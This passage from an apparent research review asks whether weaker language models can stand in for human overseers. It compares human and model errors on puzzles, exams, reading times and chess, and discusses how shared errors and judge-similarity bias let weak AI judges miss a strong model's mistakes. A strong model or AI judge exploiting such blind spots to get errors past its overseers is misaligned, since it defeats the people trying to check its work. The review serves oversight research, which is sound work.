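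Many of the recovered rules were too simple. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs behind people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method favours shorter programs, but when the researchers applied it to correct answers, it shortened the programs by only 5%. About a fifth of people's explained errors came from rules that fitted some but not all of the examples. In one puzzle, people chose the rightmost object instead of the least common one, a rule that worked for the first two examples but failed on the third.

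Reasoning models also oversimplified and settled for rules that explained only part of the evidence, to an extent that varied with their reasoning effort. People and models share these kinds of error, but they can oversimplify the same puzzle and still produce different grids. Such a model could help test whether overseers accept an explanation that covers only some of the evidence, but using it to produce training labels for a stronger model would be riskier.

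## Choosing the same wrong answer: students, small models and large models

Mistakes are easier to compare on multiple-choice exams than on open-ended puzzles, because each question has only a few wrong options, called distractors. Testing organisations often record how many students chose each one, so researchers can check whether a model that gets a question wrong chooses the same distractor as the students who also got it wrong. This comparison is stricter than error consistency, which doesn't distinguish between wrong answers.

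### The distractor that most students choose

For *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk collected 3,202 four-option questions in subjects such as mathematics, biology and reading comprehension. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average they were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers gave the same questions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion.

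The researchers determined each model's answer in two ways. In the index-based method, the model saw the question with all four options, and they took the letter to which it gave the highest probability. In the text-based method, the model saw only the question, and they took the option whose text the model gave the highest probability as a continuation, averaged over the text's length. When a model was wrong, they checked whether it had picked the wrong option that most students had picked.

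| Model | Wrong answers, by letter | Students' commonest distractor | Wrong answers, by text | Students' commonest distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 2,116 | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,309 | 54.2% | 1,886 | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 561 | 58.6% | 1,451 | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 1,323 | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 2,079 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,259 | 51.4% | 1,684 | 43.1% |
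| Llama 3 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 1,352 | 43.7% |

Every model chose the students' most common wrong answer more often than the 33% expected from picking randomly among the three distractors. Size made a fairly small difference. The largest Qwen model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only about 8 percentage points higher by letter and 4 by text. Model family mattered about as much, since the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model both scored 54.2%.

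The method used to read a model's answer mattered more than either. The largest Qwen model made three times as many mistakes when its answer was read from the text of the options as when it was read from their letters, and those mistakes were much less like the students'. Liu and colleagues suggest that the letter method is closer to what students do, because students also compare the options side by side.

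### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The 51.6% for the smallest Qwen model comes from 1,781 questions, while the 59.3% for the largest comes from 435. The questions a large model still misses may have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would raise the percentage for any model or person who missed them.

This could account for the whole difference between the two models. Suppose the small model also failed all 435 of the large model's questions and, like the large model, picked the students' most common distractor on 59.3% of them. To average 51.6% overall, it would need to pick that distractor on only 49% of its other 1,346 mistakes. The two models would then match students equally often on the questions both got wrong, and the gap in the table would come entirely from the easier questions that only the small model failed. A fair comparison would use only questions that both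 models failed, but Liu and colleagues report each model's mistakes separately.

The percentages also make the models look more different than they are in practice. By letter, the small model gave the students' most common wrong answer on about 920 of the 3,202 questions, and the large model did so on about 260. An experimenter trying to reproduce common student mistakes would get far more of them from the small model, but also about 860 other wrong answers.

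There is also no human–human ceiling to compare the models with. A typical student would not score 100% on this measure either, because students who get a question wrong don't all choose the most common distractor. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question on which 30% of students choose one distractor, 20% another and 15% the third. A student who gets it wrong has a 46% chance of picking the most common distractor. If all the questions were like this, even the smallest Qwen model would pick the most common distractor more often than individual students did.

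On that assumption, when the smallest Qwen model and a randomly chosen student both got a question wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer 37% of the time. The figure would be 39% for the largest Qwen model and 36% for two students. These figures are only an illustration, because real questions differ in how evenly students' mistakes are spread. But they suggest that the models might already match individual students about as often as students match each other, and that the effect of model size could almost disappear on a measure that compares models with individual students.

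The paper's own summary score has a similar problem. It gives partial credit for less common distractors:

alignment = share of students who chose the model's wrong option / share who chose the commonest wrong option

In the example, a model that picks the second distractor scores 20/30, or 0.67. By letter, the models averaged between 0.73 and 0.80. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that picked distractors at random would average 0.72 on this question, and a student who got it wrong would average 0.78.

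### Whether students and models find the same questions hard

Even a model that always chose the students' most common wrong answer when it erred could be a poor substitute for them if it failed on questions they find easy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. They compared how hard the questions were for the models with difficulty ratings based on real students' results. The rank correlation was 0.39 for SAT mathematics, about 0.30 for the Cambridge and SAT verbal tests, and 0.13 for the medical exam.

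The mismatch arose mainly because so many questions were easy for the models. Of the medical exam questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were each solved by over 90% of the models. When nearly every model solves a question, the results give little information about how hard it is for models, which also lowers the correlation. The opposite mismatch was very rare. Of the questions in the easiest third for students, at most 1.3% were missed by more than half of the models. Like the larger PaLM 2 models on syllogisms, these models mostly avoided human mistakes and added few of their own.

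This suggests that weaker models should fit students better, and Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) found some support for it in *Take Out Your Calculators*. They used 631 mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government test for which the share of students who answered each question correctly is public. They told each model to play 300 students of varying ability, then compared the share of simulated students who got each question right with the real share.

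| Model | Model's own accuracy | Correlation with real students in grades 4, 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69, 0.61, 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60, 0.62, 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60, 0.58, 0.62 |

A combination of three Gemma models reached 0.82 in grade 12. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker mathematical ability tend to simulate students better, but the Llama model is a clear exception, because it was less accurate than either Qwen model and its simulated students were much less like real ones. The results might be due more to something particular to Gemma than to weak mathematical ability. Parameter count seems to have mattered little, since one Qwen model is eight times the size of the other but the two were equally accurate and gave similar correlations.

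A model can also be too weak. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) argues that a simulated examinee has to make enough mistakes to show which questions are hard, but must also be competent enough to make more of them on the questions that are harder for people.

Predicting which questions students get wrong was easier than predicting which wrong answer they choose. Acquaye and colleagues also compared the most common wrong answer among simulated students with the most common among real ones. These matched on only 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. Picking a wrong answer at random would produce a match on 33% of questions with four options and 25% of those with five, so the weakest results may be no better than guessing. The paper's figures for chance, 25% and 20%, are too low because they count the right answer as a possible match.

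A match in overall ability says even less about individual mistakes, and it may hold in only one subject. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, placed 11 models on the same ability scale as students, using 489 NAEP questions. They used the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

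On grade 12 mathematics, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters was at the 49th percentile of students. On grade 12 reading it was at the 81st percentile, and on grade 4 reading it was above the 99th. An experimenter who chose this model to stand in for average students because it matched them in mathematics would have a model that reads much better than they do.

### Asking a model to answer like a weaker student

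Telling capable models to make more human mistakes may have little effect. When Li, Chen and colleagues told their models to answer as a student with limited mastery of the subject, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5, for example, went from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical exam.

Srivatsa and colleagues got much larger but unreliable changes from some models by telling them to answer as an average student in a particular grade. Their most detailed prompt also told the model to decide whether such a student would get the question right and, if not, to give the student's most likely wrong answer. With grade prompts, Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th on grade 4 reading, far below the average student it was supposed to imitate. OpenAI's o3-mini stayed above the 98th percentile on grade 4 mathematics. No combination of model and prompt matched the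 average student in every grade and both subjects.

To imitate a weaker student usefully, a model would also have to choose the wrong answers that attract weaker students in particular. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 42 models on the Cambridge reading questions. Models and people agreed somewhat on which wrong answers were popular overall (a rank correlation of 0.32), but much less on which ones separated weaker readers from stronger ones (0.09). Telling models how proficient to be did little to help. Models told to be highly proficient scored on average just 0.56 percentage points above the same models told to be weak, and only 8 of the 42 put the low, medium and high levels in the right order.

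This matters for oversight because human overseers differ in skill, as they did in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. These results suggest that giving one model several prompts would simulate nearly the same overseer each time, and so would not cover that range of skill. Using different models adds variety, but Chen and colleagues found that the differences between models only weakly resembled those between students.

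Training may work better than prompting. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, generated examples that linked a misconception to the wrong answer it would produce, and kept those in which the wrong answer also pointed back to the misconception. Models trained on these examples became better at giving the wrong answer that a particular misconception leads to. An experimenter could use this method to give a model overseer a known false belief, but would still have to find out which false beliefs real overseers have.

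### How often models share wrong answers with each other

Whether an overseer catches a stronger model's mistakes depends partly on how much it resembles people and partly on how much it resembles the stronger model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The paper also examined 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Most of those questions had ten options, so random wrong answers would match only 13% of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, and every pair matched more often than chance.

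*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports that, on the Hugging Face questions, the agreement rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. After the researchers controlled for these factors, more accurate models still agreed more.

The paper's regression for HELM gives a rough idea of how often a weak model would share the errors of a strong model it supervises. For two models from different companies, both one standard deviation above average in accuracy, it implies that they give the same wrong answer 74% of the time when both are wrong. If one of them is instead a standard deviation below average, the figure falls to 58%, still far above the 33% expected by chance.

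Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that they call CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as κ but differs in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that models assign to all the options instead of only their chosen answers. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is:

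expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models give the right answer. The last factor is the chance that two models pick the same distractor if they spread their wrong answers evenly. The observed and expected agreement then go into the same formula as for κ.

CAPA can also be calculated when only the chosen answers are available, by giving each a probability of 1. In the earlier example, two observers got 80 and 70 of 100 questions right and had 10 errors in common. Their κ was 0.21, regardless of which wrong answers they chose. If the questions have four options, the expected agreement for CAPA is 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. CAPA is then 0.29 if the two chose the same wrong answer on all 10 shared errors, and 0.05 if they never did.

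CAPA assumes that independent observers would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, two models can both choose it because of an ordinary weakness that people share. A high CAPA between two models therefore doesn't show that people would avoid the same mistake.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, divided into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that more capable models were more similar to each other. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. But they compared models of about equal ability, so the finding applies more directly to a frontier model checking another frontier model than to a small model checking a large one.

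Small models also share errors with each other when they have to produce a number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83 across all pairs. A few questions with extreme answers inflated this figure, and more robust measures gave 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. No people answered the questions, so the study can't rule out that people would make the same mistakes.

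Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work. This contrast is probably exaggerated. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. The human figures also come from different questions.

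*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared people and models on the same items. The main task was to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, and many people had labelled each item. The errors of the 32 models overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The panel predicted the distribution of people's labels about as well as two to four randomly chosen people did. Panels of five or seven models improved when the researchers replaced one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones. The strongest models were partly redundant, which fits the finding that two strong models share more mistakes than a strong and a weak one.

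### What similarity does to judging and training

Goel and colleagues tested whether models are biased towards similar models when judging answers. Nine judge models from four companies marked other models' open-ended answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers measured similarity separately, using the models' multiple-choice answers to the same questions.

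The more similar a model was to a judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because models similar to a capable judge also tend to be accurate. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

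The bias was generally stronger in small judges. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was 0.65 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The bias could also do the most harm in small judges, because they usually replace people in oversight experiments.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes one way such a bias can arise. The researchers used a judge's answers as the answer key, so a model got credit for a wrong answer whenever the judge had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge got scores that were too low, because they got no credit for right answers to questions the judge had got wrong. A small judge of this kind would therefore accept some of a strong model's errors and reject many of its correct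 answers.

Goel and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's answers improved most on tasks where the two models had been least similar. They fine-tuned four weak models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 15 language tasks, then used those models' answers to train three stronger models with 7 to 9 billion. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Tasks also differ in other ways, such as how much room the strong model has to improve, so this is moderate evidence that dissimilarity itself helps.

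Averaged over all pairs and tasks, the strong models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after training on the weak models' answers, and to 86.3% after training on the correct answers instead. Goel and colleagues then looked at the test questions that the strong models trained on correct answers got wrong but the weak models got right. The strong models trained on the weak models' answers solved 42% of these, which suggests that they had learned some things from the weak models that they would not have learned from the correct answers.

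If people are less similar to a strong model than small models are, an experiment with small models could understate how much the strong model would learn from people. But people would introduce their own mistakes, and the strong model might learn those too.

### When an overseer has to catch a strong model's errors

Shared errors matter most when an overseer has to catch the strong model's mistakes. Suppose a strong model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A person and a small model answer the same questions, and each flags every answer that differs from their own. Both are 70% accurate overall, but the person's mistakes are unrelated to the strong model's, while the small model fails on 60 of the 100 questions the strong model got wrong. When the person and the strong model are both wrong, they choose the same answer a third of the time. For the small model and the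 strong model, this happens 60% of the time, the rate found on HELM.

| On the strong model's 100 errors | Person | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 60 |
| Gives the same wrong answer as the strong model | 10 | 36 |
| Flags the strong model's error | 90 | 64 |

An experimenter who used the small model would conclude that this kind of oversight misses more than a third of the strong model's errors, when a person would miss only a tenth. The small model would be a poor stand-in even though its accuracy matched the person's exactly. This would affect any experiment where the overseer has to catch errors, including reviews of a strong model's work and debates in which one side defends the strong model's mistaken answer.

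The result assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the strong model's. The advantage shrinks if the person finds the same distractors tempting, and the student data suggest that this happens to some extent. The advantage could even reverse if people were more easily misled than small models by the kinds of mistakes strong models make.

To find out, one would have to compare people with small models, people with large models, and small models with large models on the same questions. None of these studies of language models reports all three comparisons for wrong answers. Li, Chen and colleagues come close. They found that models' estimates of how hard questions were for students agreed more with each other than with the students' results, but these were estimates of difficulty, not wrong answers. Li, Yu and Li had the necessary answers from people and models, but they studied whole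 panels and did not compare small models with large ones. In vision, the 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues made all three kinds of comparison, but it counted only whether answers were right or wrong.

One could answer the question for exams using only data that Liu and colleagues have already collected. The same students' answers are available for all 3,202 questions, and the smallest and largest Qwen models answered every one. For the questions both models got wrong, one could compare how often the small model chose the large model's wrong answer with how often students who answered wrongly chose it.

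## Reading times: a measure on which smaller language models can fit people better

Exam answers show only the result of a person's thinking, but psychologists can also follow people as they read by timing how long they spend on each word. People slow down at words they didn't expect. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so researchers can check whether people slow down at the words to which the model gives low probabilities. Larger models have often done worse on this test than smaller ones.

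### From probabilities to milliseconds

Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of a sentence stating that Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo. Suppose a small model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/256, and a large model gives it 1/2 because it has learned where Presley was born. The surprisal is 8 bits for the small model and 1 bit for the large one. If readers slow down by 3 milliseconds per bit, the small model predicts a delay of 24 milliseconds and the large one predicts 3. Many readers don't know Presley's birthplace, so the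 small model's prediction may well be closer to their actual delay.

The reading times come from two kinds of experiment. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, a device records how long their eyes rest on each word of a normally printed text. Long words take more time however predictable they are, so researchers fit one regression with factors such as word length and another that also includes surprisal. They then compare how probable each regression makes the observed times:

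ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

A higher ΔLL means that the model's surprisal explains more about how people read. ΔLL tends to grow with the number of observations, so it can rank models only within one dataset. Because these studies include no human–human ceiling, even the best-ranked model could be far from matching people.

### Larger models, worse predictions

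Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families that are now old: four versions of GPT-2, five of GPT-Neo and eight of OPT. They ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The human data were self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

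In every model family and on both datasets, the smallest model fitted the reading times best, and the fit got worse with each larger model. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset.

To find out why, the researchers looked for the words whose reading times the larger models predicted especially badly. These were mostly names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" such a high probability that the word's surprisal is close to zero, but people still need time to process a name. On the problem nouns and adjectives, surprisal from the smallest and largest models typically differed by more than 2 bits on average, a larger gap than over the whole text.

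This also made the predictions for other words worse. Because a large model's surprisal values are generally lower, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit, so it predicts reading times that are too long for conjunctions and words like "could", which have about the same surprisal in small and large models.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, ruled out memorisation as the main reason larger models fit reading times worse. Many of the test texts are available online, so large models could have seen them in training. The study therefore trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on text that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) with any test passage. The larger models still fitted worse on all five datasets. Training the models on the test passages made the reversal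 stronger, so memorisation can exaggerate it.

### Why better models used to fit better

Until about 2021, most studies had found the opposite, that models which predicted the next word better also fitted reading times better. Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell found this in 2018 when they compared models that count short word sequences with an older type of neural network. Other teams got the same result with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

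Both findings can be right, because they cover different parts of the same curve. Oh and Schuler (2023) showed this in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, using Pythia, a family of models with published saved versions from many points in training. The eight models they used, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. For most of them, the fit to human reading times improved until about 2 billion tokens of training and then declined. At the peak, size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, the larger the model, the worse it fitted.

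The researchers also trained eight smaller models, the largest of which matched the smallest Pythia model in size. In this group, fit improved with size up to a model with only two layers, then worsened. The models below that size fitted worse because they were too limited to learn what readers expect. When the researchers plotted fit against skill at predicting the next word, models of all sizes lay on one continuous curve. The early studies had tested models on the rising side of this curve, and the later ones had tested models on the falling side.

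A "less capable" model in this research can therefore be a large one early in its training. Size matters mainly because larger models learn more from the data after their fit to reading times peaks. Even at the peak, the models had been trained on far more words than a typical child encounters, since Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English speaker has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12. The fit to reading times rises and then falls, much as tempting reasoning errors do, but its decline begins in models far too weak to reason well.

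### What happens at the turning point

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the figure of 2 billion tokens was a coincidence. They proposed that the fit starts to worsen when a model rapidly develops specialised attention heads, which they call a phase transition. Some of these heads follow grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Others, called induction heads, copy earlier patterns. If a text contains "Anna Petrovna" and later "Anna", an induction head raises the probability of "Petrovna".

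To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained small models with different batch sizes, which changed how many tokens a model had seen when the heads appeared. The peak in fit moved with the appearance of the heads, from around 64 million tokens in some of the small models to around 2 billion in Pythia. The two events coincided on three of the four reading datasets, all except MECO, which has known errors.

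The evidence that the heads cause the decline is weaker. If they caused it directly, switching them off should restore the fit. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off heads one at a time in five models at several stages of training, but found no link between a head's specialisation and its effect on the fit that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The researchers then penalised models during training for forming the specialised heads. Discouraging the grammatical heads generally left models with a better fit to reading times at the end of training, while discouraging the copying heads had mixed results. Neither penalty fully stopped the decline in fit. The researchers conclude that the transition probably changes what a model learns afterwards. The fit of their one-layer model also began to decline, although a single layer can't form induction heads, so those heads can't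 be the whole cause.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue for a simpler explanation, that reading times mostly reflect how often words occur and which words commonly follow each other. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, which leaves little time to work out what the whole preceding passage implies. Models learn these simple statistics early in training and more complex ones later.

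Saved versions of the Pythia models fitted reading times better when their surprisal was closer to surprisal based on two-word sequences. For the time readers first spent on a word, the correlation between this closeness and the fit was 0.99 on one English dataset and 0.97 on another. Successive versions of the same model are very similar, so these high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. They also can't establish that the word statistics cause the fit.

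### Chinese readers

The reversal is less reliable outside English. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested how well they predicted the eye movements of three groups of readers. The table shows ΔLL for the total time spent on each word, averaged over the later part of training.

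| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On the novel, larger models consistently fitted reading times better. On the news reports, a medium-sized model fitted best, and on the encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model was by far the worst. A study of only one of these texts could have led to the conclusion that fit improves with model size, worsens with it, or improves and then worsens.

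Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of text may matter, but they used only one story, so they couldn't separate the effect of its genre from that of its other features. Genre alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the reversal appeared in English when Oh and colleagues tested models against the eye movements of people reading an Agatha Christie novel.

The Chinese results also count against the account based on simple word statistics. During training, the largest model's surprisal moved away from the statistics of three-word sequences by the same amount on the novel and the news reports. But for the novel, its fit to reading times fell only 3% from its peak, compared with 24% for the news reports.

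### Large models may contain the smaller model's predictions

A model's earlier layers may also match people more closely than its final output does. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal at every layer of 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, as if each model had stopped at that layer and predicted the next word. When they used the best-fitting layer of each model, larger models fitted people's reading times at least as well as smaller ones.

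The best-fitting layers depended on the reading task. For self-paced reading of one set of stories, the average ΔLL was about 24 in the first fifth of the layers and 7 in the last fifth. When other people read the same stories in a slower task, choosing which of two words continued the sentence, the average was about 2 in the early layers and 32 in the late ones.

Larger models also have more layers, so it is easier to find one that fits. Even so, the finding weakens the claim that large models process language in a less human way, and supports the narrower claim that their final predictions are too accurate to match human reading times. Oh and Linzen recommend models that are trained on less text, retain less of what they learned and keep less information about earlier parts of a text, which is the language equivalent of blurring an image model's pictures.

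Which model fits people best can depend on what is measured, even when people are only reading. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) studied the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is related to the word's meaning. After the first 2 billion tokens of training, larger Pythia models predicted the N400 better but reading times worse. However, *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models were worse at predicting brain scans.

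### From reading to judging

Reading times provide the strongest evidence so far that a less capable model can be closer to people than a more capable one. The result holds across several model families and many English datasets, and it persists when the training text excludes the test passages. But reading times don't measure mistakes. Someone can pause at a name like "Tupelo" and still understand the sentence, or read a false claim smoothly and believe it.

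Surprisal also works poorly at the point where readers do make a mistake and have to correct it. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." Readers at first tend to think that the hiker found a dog, and "was" shows them that they misread the sentence. The researchers compared these sentences with clearer versions and tested 409 sets of surprisal values. Averaged over three types of misleading sentence, the results at the word that reveals the misreading were:

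| Effect of the misleading wording | People | Largest effect predicted from surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word when readers then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers looked back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time before moving past the word, when readers looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the small delay in forward reading fairly well but missed most of the rereading. Larger models and those with more training predicted even smaller effects, so the less capable models were slightly closer to people, though none came close. This matters for oversight because checking an AI's work involves noticing that something is wrong and going back over it.

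People also read differently when they check an answer than when they read a story. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) tested 30 models on several kinds of reading, and surprisal from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model predicted reading times best. But surprisal was less useful when people were looking for specific information or rereading a text, and overseers often do both.

That Pythia model would also be a very poor overseer. It has about a seventh as many parameters as the smallest Qwen model in the exam study by Liu and colleagues, and that Qwen model got more than half the questions wrong. Choosing a stand-in by how well it fits reading times could therefore lead to one that can't do the overseer's job at all.

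People's reading limits may lead them to wrong judgements that models avoid. Oh and Linzen report that people sometimes accept ungrammatical sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty" because they mistake the nearby singular noun for the subject. Transformer models make this error much less often. This difference between people and models doesn't establish that smaller models are closer to people.

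Researchers could connect reading times with oversight by timing people as they read arguments with known flaws, then asking them whether each argument is sound. They could give the same arguments to models of different sizes and check whether the models that best predict the reading times also accept the flawed arguments that the readers accepted. Without such a test, reading times give no reason to prefer a small model as a substitute for a human judge.

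## Chess: weakened engines compared with models trained on human moves

Developers built most of the models discussed so far to perform well, and researchers then checked how closely the models' mistakes resembled people's. An experimenter who needs a human-like overseer could instead build one, either by handicapping a strong system until it performs only as well as a person or by training a model to predict what people do. Both methods exist in chess, where people have long wanted weaker computer opponents and websites have recorded an enormous number of human moves.

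### Stockfish, Leela and Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared weakened engines with models trained on human moves, using games from Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating was 1525, and about 10% of players were above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three quarters of the time.

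The researchers made nine test sets, one for each 100-point band from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They excluded the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. For each position, a program had to predict the move the person had played.

The comparison used weakened versions of two strong engines, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish, the reigning computer champion at the time, searches through possible continuations, and its weaker versions were limited in how many moves ahead they could look. Chess websites usually weaken engines this way. Leela learned by playing against itself, so its weaker versions were copies saved earlier in training.

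For the second method, they took the kind of neural network that Leela uses and trained it on human games instead. They made nine models called Maia, one per rating band, each trained on 12 million games. Maia doesn't look ahead, because even a little searching lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. The table shows which players' moves each program matched best.

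| Program | Human moves matched | Rating of those players |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 5 moves ahead | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, late in training | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
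| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Weakening an engine did not make it play like a weaker person. The strongest versions of Stockfish play far better than any of the people studied, yet they predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than the weakened versions did. Leela's early versions predicted the weakest players more accurately than stronger ones, but its late versions predicted even the weakest players better than the early versions did. Each Maia model was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 model predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and this equaled the highest accuracy either engine reached at any level.

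The opposite happened with reading times, where stopping a model's training early often made it fit people better. Language models learn from human text from the start, but Leela never trains on human games, and its early versions play badly in a different way from people.

### Why equal strength doesn't mean equal mistakes

A rating depends only on results, so two players with the same rating can lose their games for different reasons. Suppose a simplified engine examines every possible sequence of three moves and nothing beyond. It will never overlook a bishop in the far corner that is about to take its queen, but it will take a pawn even if that allows a trap on the fifth move. A person considers only a few moves and may well miss the bishop, but may recognise the trap from earlier games. The engine and the person could win equally often against each other and almost never blunder in the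 same position.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did not rate the engines on the human scale, so they couldn't compare an engine with people of exactly equal strength. But their comparison of the programs with each other supports the same point. The Maia models trained on 1100-rated and 1900-rated players chose the same move in 65% of positions, while no Maia model agreed with any engine in more than 63%.

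Chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and the reverse, according to researchers who used Lichess puzzles to test whether a strong language model can learn from a weak one's answers. They did not measure how often this happens. Lichess rates its puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the player, so a puzzle's rating measures its difficulty for people. An experimenter who uses these ratings to pick easy puzzles for a model may therefore give it hard ones.

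### How well Maia predicts mistakes

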